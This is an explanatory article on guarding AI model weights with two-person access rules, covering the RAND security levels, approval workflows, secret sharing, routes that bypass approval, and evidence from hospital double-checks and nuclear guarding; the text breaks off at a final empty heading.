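# Two-party access control and cloud security for AI model weights

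## Model weights, their attackers, and the two-person rule

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning system learns during training and then uses to turn inputs into outputs. A company that has trained a large AI model stores its weights as files, usually on a cloud provider's servers. Anyone who copies the files has the model, so developers protect them in several ways. One common protection is two-party control, a rule that nobody can access the weights without the approval of a second authorised person. It is also called two-key access, dual authorisation, multiparty authorisation and the two-person rule ("two-man rule" in older sources). Developers combine it with caps on how much data can leave a network and with the cloud provider's own security. Many security specialists expect this combination to stop most thieves but doubt that it would stop a powerful state that had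 made the theft a priority. Much of the evidence for both expectations is expert judgement, not measurement.

### What the weights are and how much space they take

In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav described weights as "just a very, very long series of numbers", often tens of millions or billions and sometimes trillions. Together, the numbers encode what the model has learned from its training data, though no single number means anything on its own.

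Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, the US research organisation RAND (2024) assumed terabyte-scale files and expected frontier models (the most capable of their time) to grow considerably larger. RAND treated this size as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. The advantage is real on a network but much smaller in a server room, because a portable drive that holds two terabytes fits in a pocket.

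Size also separates weights from a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, and many training techniques. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that experts at their workshop worried about such ideas leaking through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Weights can contain a trillion numbers, too many to memorize or pass on in conversation, so a thief has to move a large file out of a computer system. This gives the defender a specific thing to guard.

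### Why a theft cannot be undone

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, so the developer still has the original and may not notice. SecurityWeek warned that an advanced intruder could do this without altering the original. Discovering the theft does not help much, because the developer cannot disable the stolen copy, which runs on any suitable computer without contacting the developer. By contrast, a company can cancel a stolen password or replace a leaked encryption key, because its own systems check them.

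RAND's argument for concentrating on weights turns on what the thief gets to skip. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a vast collection of data and a long series of research improvements. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Whoever has the finished weights pays none of this and needs only two things:

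- computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word);
- the architecture, which many more employees know than can reach the weights, and which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights themselves.

The half-cent figure applies to a large service that keeps its machines busy. A thief with a multi-terabyte model would still need a server with enough specialised chips to hold it, though cloud companies rent such machines by the hour. The cost of running stolen weights therefore limits who can use them, but much less than the cost of training limits who can produce them.

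The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because usage logs, account bans and the filters that screen questions and answers all run on the developer's servers. Training can also make the model itself refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that a stolen research idea can improve many future models, but only for a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file provides a working capability immediately.

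A stolen model does not improve by itself, and it becomes less valuable to a competitor as better models appear, but a capability that was dangerous at the time of the theft remains dangerous. An attacker can also obtain something like the model without copying the file. RAND lists "distillation" among its attack methods, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. Two-party control over the files does not prevent this, because the attacker uses the same public service as any customer.

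### One set of weights in a cloud

A model exists in many copies over its lifetime. RAND listed five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal company use, services offered to the public, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises.

The weights first appear on a training cluster, a group of linked machines with thousands of specialised chips, each holding a portion of the model in memory. The training program saves all the weights at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. The company's storage therefore contains a series of unfinished models long before training ends, and a late one may be almost as valuable as the final model.

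These snapshots go into cloud storage encrypted. A thief who obtains the encrypted file without the key cannot use it, so the problem of guarding a huge file becomes one of guarding a short key. Cloud customers typically keep the key in a key management service, which releases or uses it only under set conditions.

Researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower task), test it for dangerous abilities and try to make it run faster. Each project may create another copy, which can remain after the project ends. RAND included "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in its list of ways around a security system. Requiring a second person to approve access to the main store doesn't protect a copy forgotten in another folder. RAND called gathering all copies onto a small number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control.

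When the company starts selling the model, it loads the weights onto the servers that answer users. Encryption in storage doesn't protect the weights there, because the server must decrypt them to compute with them and keep them in memory for as long as it is answering questions. An attacker who controls the server may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps memory encrypted and shields it from the machine's operator during processing.

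Both people and programs need access to the weights. Engineers repair failed training runs and researchers change models, but programs do most of the reading. A training job loads its last snapshot after a crash, and the public service loads the weights onto extra servers when demand rises, at any hour. If two people had to approve each of these reads, the service would stop. In practice, a two-party rule can govern what people do directly and who may change the programs, while the programs keep a standing permission to load the weights. An attacker who cannot persuade two employees may therefore look for a program that already has permission.

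The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number severely, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's proposal reduces this conflict but does not settle it. Most work on a model does not require reading and copying the whole file, so a company can let researchers run or adjust the model through a restricted interface that never gives them the weights.

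### Grades of attacker and levels of security

Whether any of these protections is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attack a system at each level should withstand.

| Grade of attack | Resources for one operation, at most roughly | Matching security level |
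|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
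| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be said to stop most such operations |

The grades are points on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of the grades below it. Resources define each grade, and the type of attacker only illustrates it, so a state agency that spends two weeks on a casual attempt is not mounting an OC5 attack. The budgets leave out what an attacker already owns. An intelligence service with decades of investment in hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost, so $10 million goes much further for it than for a newcomer.

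OC3 combines two different threats. A criminal group has skill and equipment but starts outside the company. An insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who steals or helps someone else steal, may have little hacking skill and not need any. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. Two-party control enters the scheme with insiders, whom RAND left out of the threats that SL2 addresses. RAND first recommends multiparty authorisation at SL3.

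### Where the two-person rule comes from

The two-person rule is older than cloud computing and originally had nothing to do with copying data. Its best-known military use is in the custody and launch of nuclear weapons. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the practice into a general principle for software, which they called separation of privilege. They credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers. Their two examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two different people act (passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005).

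They reasoned that the owner of a lock with two keys can keep the keys apart and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for them. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. At a bank, the customer holds one key and the bank the other, and the two have separate interests. Two engineers on the same team share a manager, a deadline and perhaps a friendship, so the second key gives less independence.

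The modern standard for computer systems is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-3(2), "dual authorization", requires two authorised individuals to approve certain privileged commands or other actions before a system carries them out. NIST also calls this "two-person control" and says its purpose is to reduce insider risk. Each organisation decides which commands and actions the control covers, so a company that applies it only to deleting backups can claim to use it as truthfully as one that applies it to every copy of its weights. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and cautions organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could endanger the public or the environment.

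The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the most prominent case of an organisation adopting the rule after a theft. Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. He was a system administrator, and the people who maintain computers can often read what is on them. In 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators now needed another administrator present to access or move key information, and that server rooms would stay locked except to two-person teams. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quoted him as saying that some 15,000 sites needed fixing, and compared the effort to locking a barn after the horse has gone. Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator* put the number of administrators at 1,000 and noted that other intelligence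 agencies already had such a rule. According to Fox News, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said the rule would apply wherever administrators had "elevated" clearance to read sensitive information.

Three years later the US Department of Defense Inspector General checked the results. Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms was one of 40 security initiatives that the NSA had begun after the leak, and by June 2015 the agency had told Congress that 34 of them were complete. The auditors examined seven, chosen because they carried higher risk. They found that two worked as intended, two were only partly in place, and the NSA had not effectively carried out the other three. Two-person control was only partly in place. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, and at three of the four sites they visited the auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside the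 protected rooms. Government Executive (2017) instead reported that the NSA had implemented four of the seven initiatives.

Failures in the controls around the two-person rule mattered as much. The NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to move data on removable media, and it had not fully deployed technology to monitor privileged users. The Inspector General concluded that the programme did not fully meet its aim of making it harder for insiders to carry data out. The auditors' four sites were not a statistical sample, so the unlocked racks are not evidence of how common the problem was across the agency. One of the three sites, however, was the Utah Data Center, which was built to hold the agency's data.

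## How a two-party access request works and what it guarantees

The NSA's two-person rule relied on key management, locked racks and a short list of privileged staff, and auditors found gaps in all three. A two-party rule for model weights needs similar support, most of it in software. Following a single request shows where that support is needed.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a training run keeps failing and an engineer needs to open a saved copy of the weights to find out why. She has no standing right to do so. *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes this kind of arrangement for Google's internal services, where engineers are eligible for a powerful role but get it only when they ask and a colleague agrees. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines much the same sequence for model weights.

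The engineer signs in with a physical security key, a small device that she plugs into her laptop. The key gives a cryptographic response that works only for the genuine login page, so a thief who has her password, or who lures her to a fake page, still cannot sign in. RAND asks for such keys at SL2, and asks that she use the key again for each sensitive action or when a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since she last used it. The key does not help if malicious software is already running on her laptop, because the software can act in her name once she signs in.

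She then names the resource she wants and gives a reason. A free-text reason stops very little, since a thief can also type "debugging". In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend tying the request to a record that software can check, such as an incident number or a customer's case. The system can then refuse if the incident does not exist or is unrelated to the resource. For its more sensitive services, Google accepts only requests that cite an emergency still in progress. With these checks, a thief has to find or fake a plausible incident, and a curious employee has no valid reason to give.

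A two-party access request takes effect only if a second authorised person approves it. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes this process in JIT Access, a tool that grants temporary permissions on cloud resources. The approver receives an email and follows a link to see the resource, the role and the reason for the request. If the approver ignores it, the requester doesn't get access. To get through this step, an insider or an outsider who has taken over one person's account would need to recruit an accomplice, compromise a second person's account, or fool an honest approver with a convincing request.

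The value of an approval depends on what it covers. Someone who approves four hours of administrator access has agreed to whatever the requester does in that time, while someone who approves one well-defined command knows what will happen. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow approvals for this reason. They also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a colleague standing at their desk, and that an approval system is of little use unless people can say no. The procedure also cannot prevent approvers from making ordinary mistakes.

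After approval, the system issues a temporary credential that covers one resource and one kind of access. Google's grants typically last less than a day. Google also steers much of the work through safe proxies, programs that run only a fixed set of commands on a person's behalf, and requires a second person to approve the risky ones. Anyone who steals the credential therefore gets limited access for a few hours. This limit is useful for most systems but weak for a file that a thief needs to copy only once. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief can copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, well within the life of a four-hour credential. The credential's scope and any separate cap on outgoing data therefore matter more than its duration.

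The system logs the request, the approver and, ideally, every command. Logging doesn't block misuse as it happens, but it deters people who expect to answer for what they did, and it helps investigators afterwards. An entry showing only that an engineer opened an interactive session doesn't show what she did in it, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions. The engineer must also be unable to alter the log. RAND's benchmark for SL2 calls for a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits, and at SL4 the hardware must prevent editing.

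Finally, the credential expires automatically. Otherwise, permissions accumulate as people change teams and nobody remembers to remove them, and a stolen laptop may still provide access its owner no longer needs. RAND's rule at SL3 is that nobody has persistent access.

These steps guarantee that no one person, and no attacker holding one person's account, can open the weights through this procedure. The guarantee covers the moment of access but little of what follows. Once the second person approves the request, the requester works alone within the limits of the credential, and if it lets her read the whole file, she can copy it. RAND closes this gap only at SL5, which requires another trusted person to be present whenever anyone, regardless of seniority, interacts with the system.

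### Software that checks and keys that nobody holds whole

A company can enforce the two-party rule with software that can open the weights but does so only when a policy allows it. In a design Google describes, an engineer sends her command to a proxy, an intermediary program, instead of running it on the server. The proxy logs the command, checks that she belongs to the administrators' group and, because the command is sensitive, waits for approval from a member of a separate group of leads. It then runs the command and returns the result. Except in emergencies, the server refuses direct connections, so she can't bypass the proxy.

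This approach suits almost any kind of action, and a company can extend it by editing a configuration file. The company also has to trust everyone who can edit that file or add names to the group of leads, the people who maintain the proxy, the login system that identifies the requester, and the machine that runs it all. An attacker who controls any one of these may not need the requester or the approver, because the software can already open the weights. Designers can give attackers less to target, as JIT Access does by keeping no database of approval requests, partly so that nobody can gain privileges by breaking into one. But JIT Access still works by changing the cloud's access rules, so whoever controls the tool can presumably change them too.

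Cryptography can enforce the rule without giving any one program or person that power. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide data, such as the key that decrypts the weights, into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

For two-party control *k* is 2, and the method amounts to drawing a straight line. Write the secret as a number *s* and pick a random slope *r*. Person 1 receives *s* + *r*, person 2 receives *s* + 2*r*, and so on, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Take the prime 11, the secret 7 and the slope 3:

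- Person 1 holds 7 + 3 = 10.
- Person 2 holds 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Together they subtract: 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. That is the slope, and 10 − 3 gives back the secret, 7.

Person 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits the value 10 with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. A real key uses a prime hundreds of bits long. For a larger *k*, the straight line is replaced by a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

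The scheme tolerates both loss and theft. If a company divides a key into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it, a fire can destroy two and a thief can secretly copy two of the others. The owners can still rebuild the key from their remaining three pieces, while the thief's two reveal nothing about it. No administrator can override this guarantee, because it is mathematical rather than a matter of policy.

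Shamir's method protects the key only while it is split. Anyone who controls the machine that creates and splits the key, or the machine that later rebuilds it, can get the whole key while the key is on it. The method therefore removes the need to trust any single holder, but the participants must still trust both machines and trust each other not to keep a copy of the rebuilt key.

Threshold signatures avoid the need to rebuild a private key from its pieces. A digital signature is a proof, made with a private key, that the key's holder approved a message. In a threshold scheme, each person uses a piece of the key to compute a partial signature, and enough partial signatures combine into a valid one without the whole key ever existing in one place. If the storage system requires such a signature before it gives access to the weights, one compromised employee cannot produce it alone. The company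 still has to trust the storage system to check the signature, and the decrypted weights still end up on a machine.

Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally, combine features of both approaches. In the version run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), each approver registers a public key with the device and signs approvals with the matching private key, according to AWS's *registerQuorumPubKey*. The device checks the signatures, so nobody can fake an approval without an approver's private key. But the device holds each protected key whole, and its software applies the approval rule.

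Hardware modules from Thales, another manufacturer, can divide the secret for an administrative role among several physical tokens, according to its *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*. Thales also sells a version that people unlock with a password. Its *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* lists dual control as unavailable on that version, since anyone who knows the password can use the role. Owning a hardware module therefore doesn't show that an organization has two-party control. With either product, the customer trusts the manufacturer, the device's software and whoever set the quorum.

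A strict quorum can also lock out its owners. AWS advises customers to have at least two more officers than the minimum number of approvers, which means at least four officers for a two-person quorum.

These devices and schemes for guarding keys suit rare events, such as creating a master key or changing who may use it. They are much less suitable for servers that must load the weights at any hour without waiting for someone to approve. AWS lists both the use and the management of keys among the services that a quorum can protect. But an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, reports that customers treat quorum-protected keys as a predominantly "human" activity, which is weak but plausible evidence about practice. For unattended machines, a company can instead have its key management service release the key only after checking a signed report of what software the machine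 is running.

### How much a second person helps: an illustration

The figures in this example are invented, and no public data set provides real ones. Suppose any two authorised people can open the weights together, and an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising any given one of them over some period, by taking over her account and devices or by winning her cooperation. Suppose also that compromising one person doesn't make compromising another more likely.

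If *p* is the 2% chance that the attacker compromises a given authorised person and *N* is the number of authorised people, the chance of compromising at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of compromising at least two is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), where the last term removes the cases with exactly one. The lower rows of the table add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all the approvers at once.

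| Authorised people | One compromised person is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| 20, with a 1% common-cause failure | 34% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 5, with a 1% common-cause failure | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Requiring a second person cuts the risk from 33% to 6% for the group of 20 and from 9.6% to 0.4% for the group of five, a much larger proportional reduction. The smaller group benefits more because it has only 10 possible pairs, compared with 190 in the group of 20. The risk under a two-person rule rises roughly with the square of the group's size and roughly with the square of *p*. If better laptops and training halved the individual risk to 1%, the two-person figure for 20 people would fall from 6% to about 1.7%.

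The common-cause failure keeps the total risk from falling below 1%. With five people and three required approvals, the attacker's chance of compromising enough individuals is less than one in ten thousand, but the total risk is still about 1%. Requiring a fourth or fifth approval would barely change that, so the company gains more by looking for what all its approvers have in common.

In a large organisation, the requester and the approver often use workstations that the same department manages in the same way, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several or all of them. Barrett and colleagues call this a key weakness of multiparty approval. Google found it expensive and hard to sustain a second, hardened workstation for each sensitive user. The chapter suggests instead that the requester confirm very risky operations on a hardened phone, which runs different software.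 This protects against a takeover of the workstations, but a dishonest requester would simply confirm her own request, so a second person's approval is still needed. Google's engineers regard the two measures together as a very strong defence with relatively little overhead.

The example also favors the defender by assuming that an honest approver never falls for a false request and that each person's risk of being compromised is independent. Colleagues on one team receive the same deceptive emails and may share the same grievance. An attacker also needs to fool or recruit people without alarming them, but RAND's experts pointed out that an intelligence service need not reveal itself to an employee. It can pose as anyone and invent a purpose that the employee already supports, such as greater openness or slower AI development. Two people with the same convictions might both respond to the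 same story.

### Routes that need no approval

The process described so far applies to people who request access. There are also five ways to reach the weights without a request: through the service accounts that load them to answer users, changes to the code that reads them, the administrators of the approval system, emergency access, and copies that nobody is tracking.

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. The servers that answer customers use one with standing permission to load the weights. Anyone who can run their own program under that account, or slip a few lines into the program already running there, can read the weights without requesting access. The remedy is to apply the two-person rule to the code that runs under the account.

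Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company applies two-party control to software on Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres. An engineer other than the author must approve each change to the source code. A build system that the engineers who write the code cannot interfere with turns the source into a program and attaches a signed certificate recording what went into it. When someone tries to start the program under a given identity, Borg checks the program against that identity's policy before issuing the identity's credentials. A separate process checks running programs again at least once a day. An engineer who wants the public-facing service to leak weights must therefore get a colleague to approve the code that does it.

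RAND recommends the same kind of rule at SL3, with at least two people approving every update to sensitive code. It stresses that nobody should be able to skip approval through a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect. Otherwise an attacker who has control of two employees' laptops could propose and approve a malicious change while the rest of the team is asleep.

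Code review has gaps that matter to AI developers. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the review controls it applies to its own code when outside developers change open-source code. It also lists the iterative development of machine-learning code among the few cases poorly suited to human review before deployment. Google says it compensates with alternative controls, which it does not describe. Researchers at an AI company routinely write this kind of machine-learning code, and much of it runs on machines that hold weights.

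Administrators of the approval system can change its rules. One who can add approvers could create a second account and use it to approve her own request. AWS's quorum feature can prevent this. Once a customer turns it on for user management, an officer who tries to create a user alone gets an error message. The same rule covers deleting users and changing other people's passwords. At Google, changing the policy that governs a service is a code change, so it needs review. Systems that issue credentials are harder to protect this way. RAND warns that an attacker who takes over one can produce valid credentials at will, for people who never requested them.

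Emergency access exists because approval systems fail and because outages happen when approvers are asleep. Engineers call it "breakglass", after fire alarms. For ordinary Google services, a developer can override the code check in an emergency by giving a reason, and the system notifies the central security team. For the most critical services, even emergency access needs a second person, with one exception. If Google has locked itself out, one person can get in alone, which is a sensible compromise. The keys for that case are kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

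RAND's experts were particularly worried about emergency access elsewhere. They described companies where someone in operations or the legal department could reach all the encryption keys for administrative or compliance reasons, even though everyone else faced several layers of protection. Some of these people are not technical and are easier to deceive. RAND's answer at SL5 is to have no recovery route, so losing a key means losing the data. Few companies would accept that for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train unless they held other copies, each of which would need the same protection.

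The simplest way around the procedure is to steal an untracked copy of the weights, which requires no one's approval. At SL2, RAND allows a company either to prevent employees from making such copies or to search its network for them regularly. By SL3, it expects the company to prevent them. Copying the full weights to a new data centre then requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the approval covers a fixed number of copies.

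### Using the model without copying it, and who may do so

RAND recommends restricted interfaces, which limit the access that an approval grants. Under its SL3 benchmark, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly. Researchers could still fine-tune a model, for example, by using two functions. One accepts inputs and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other accepts the error signals from that layer and passes them back through the model so that training can adjust the weights.

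Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model, because a program can call it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting users choose any loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, because an engineer can design one whose scores reveal the weights. Where researchers need more freedom, RAND suggests letting them run any code they like in an environment that releases very little data, or in a room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out. These designs would considerably limit researchers' choice of tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights and so satisfies none of the designs. For SL5, it proposes specialised hardware modules that would store the weights and never release them,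 but in 2024 it knew of no implementation.

These interfaces bear directly on the dispute among RAND's experts over whether the number of authorised people must fall to the low tens. Instead of choosing a single number, RAND's benchmark for SL3 sets a cap for each kind of access:

- 100 people may run arbitrary code in the environment with limited output;
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
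- 20 may make copies.

In the 2% example, if any two people in a group could together take the file, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of compromising a pair among 100 people and a 2.3% chance among 12. On these assumptions, the experts who demanded a severe cut in access are right about groups whose members can copy the weights. Their argument is much weaker for a group of 100 who can only use the model through a narrow interface, because compromising two of them would still not give the attacker the file.

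The example also partly supports the sceptics. It assumes that each person's risk stays at 2% however small the group, but a determined attacker, such as a state, could give each person far more attention if the list had only five names. If that raised the individual risk to 10%, the chance of compromising two of the five would be about 8%, worse than the 6% for 20 people at 2%. A small group is easier to screen and equip, so the risk might not rise that far, and no published figures settle the question. A small group also needs enough approvers to cover nights, holidays and departures without a lockout.

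RAND's experts did not resolve the question. They argued most over the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the benefits and costs varied widely.

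## Studies of whether a second person catches errors and abuse

The 2% example assumed that an honest approver never approves a thief's request. Nobody appears to have published a trial that tests this assumption for model weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the closest, a trial of a related arrangement. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic on a way to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Anthropic supplied the model, the institute supplied biology questions, and each could approve or deny the computations. The evaluation took under two hours, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and the questions were also public. The trial showed that the procedure works when both parties follow the rules, but it did not test whether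 either would notice an abusive request.

Other fields have measured second checks for longer, and hospitals have the most data.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before one of them gives a high-risk medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse reaches an answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

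Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know whether anyone had checked the dose then compared it with the patient's records.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check on 92.5% of these and an independent check on only 36 (1%). The other 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none. Double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.21. That range is wide enough to include a useful benefit, partly because so few doses went without a full check. The study is strong evidence that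 a rule requiring double-checks can produce almost entirely primed ones, and weaker evidence that primed checks are useless. It included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

The results looked better where the second check was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error in the checked doses were 0.71 times the odds in the unchecked ones. A nurse who asks for help may have a specific doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

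In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found only 13 studies of double-checking and judged three of them to be of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Across the 13 studies, nurses followed it for 52% to 97% of doses. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

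Individual studies point in different directions:

- An older comparison found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. According to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers who made that comparison themselves doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.
- A hospital in the Australian state of Victoria let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier, as *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* recounts. Those numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.
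- An audit of recorded errors, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found lower odds of harm where staff had double-checked. Because the audit started from errors that had already happened, it cannot show how many the checks prevented.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce but urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. The disagreement is largely about a practice that hospitals rarely carry out as intended. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists obstacles including interruptions,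 heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary, and notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent. An approval log for model weights has the same weakness, because it records that somebody clicked "approve" but not whether that person reviewed the request.

### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Engineers make machines more reliable by adding spare parts, but the benefit depends on the parts failing independently, and people affect one another.

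Sagan described three ways in which extra people can reduce security. One is the common-mode error, another name for the common-cause failure in the 2% example. A second aircraft engine protects against the failure of the first, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard is another person terrorists might recruit.

Reviewers may also shirk, each doing less because others share the responsibility. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) applies this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman, a specialist in how people use technology, suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed the error, though one crash cannot prove it.

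The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe the system is safer. A company that trusts its two-party rule might, for example, give more people the right to make requests. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects. Common-mode errors made security worse as guards were added, and shirking made the extra guards less efficient. Overcompensation did not cause the decline in security, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. He based the simulation on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true but gives little independent evidence for them.

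Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects could exist but pointed out that there were no public data on their strength. He showed how much the conclusion depends on that strength. Suppose a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time. If each of *n* guards independently has a chance *e* of stopping it, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. Shirking lowers *e* as the force grows. The table gives the force's chance of success under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives.

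| Guards | Each added guard costs every guard 15 percentage points | Each added guard leaves every guard 85% as effective | Each added guard leaves every guard 95% as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

When the same assumptions are applied to people reviewing an access request, a second reviewer helps under all three. A third reviewer adds nothing under Sagan's assumption but helps considerably under the mildest one. Shirking is therefore a better argument against long chains of approval than against having a second reviewer. Bunn also noted that a two-person rule needs enough staff, so a very small group may have to leave people alone with what they guard.

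At a 2017 panel, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed (transcript in CISAC, 2017). They went on to collect cases in which something had gone wrong, so *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) shows how protection fails but not how often.

In two of the cases, the same threat or grievance affected both members of a trusted pair. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as police officers, took their families hostage and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, conspired to kill her after she ordered a violent crackdown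 on Sikh separatists. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused for political reasons.

In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies of insiders accounted for about 10% of the crimes. This suggests that most insiders act alone, which supports a two-party rule. But the figure comes from sites where many thieves presumably did not need a partner, and a rule that required one could raise the share of conspiracies. Nuclear security specialists seem to have given conspiracies little weight, since none of those surveyed by Bunn and a colleague rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

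### How often people refuse

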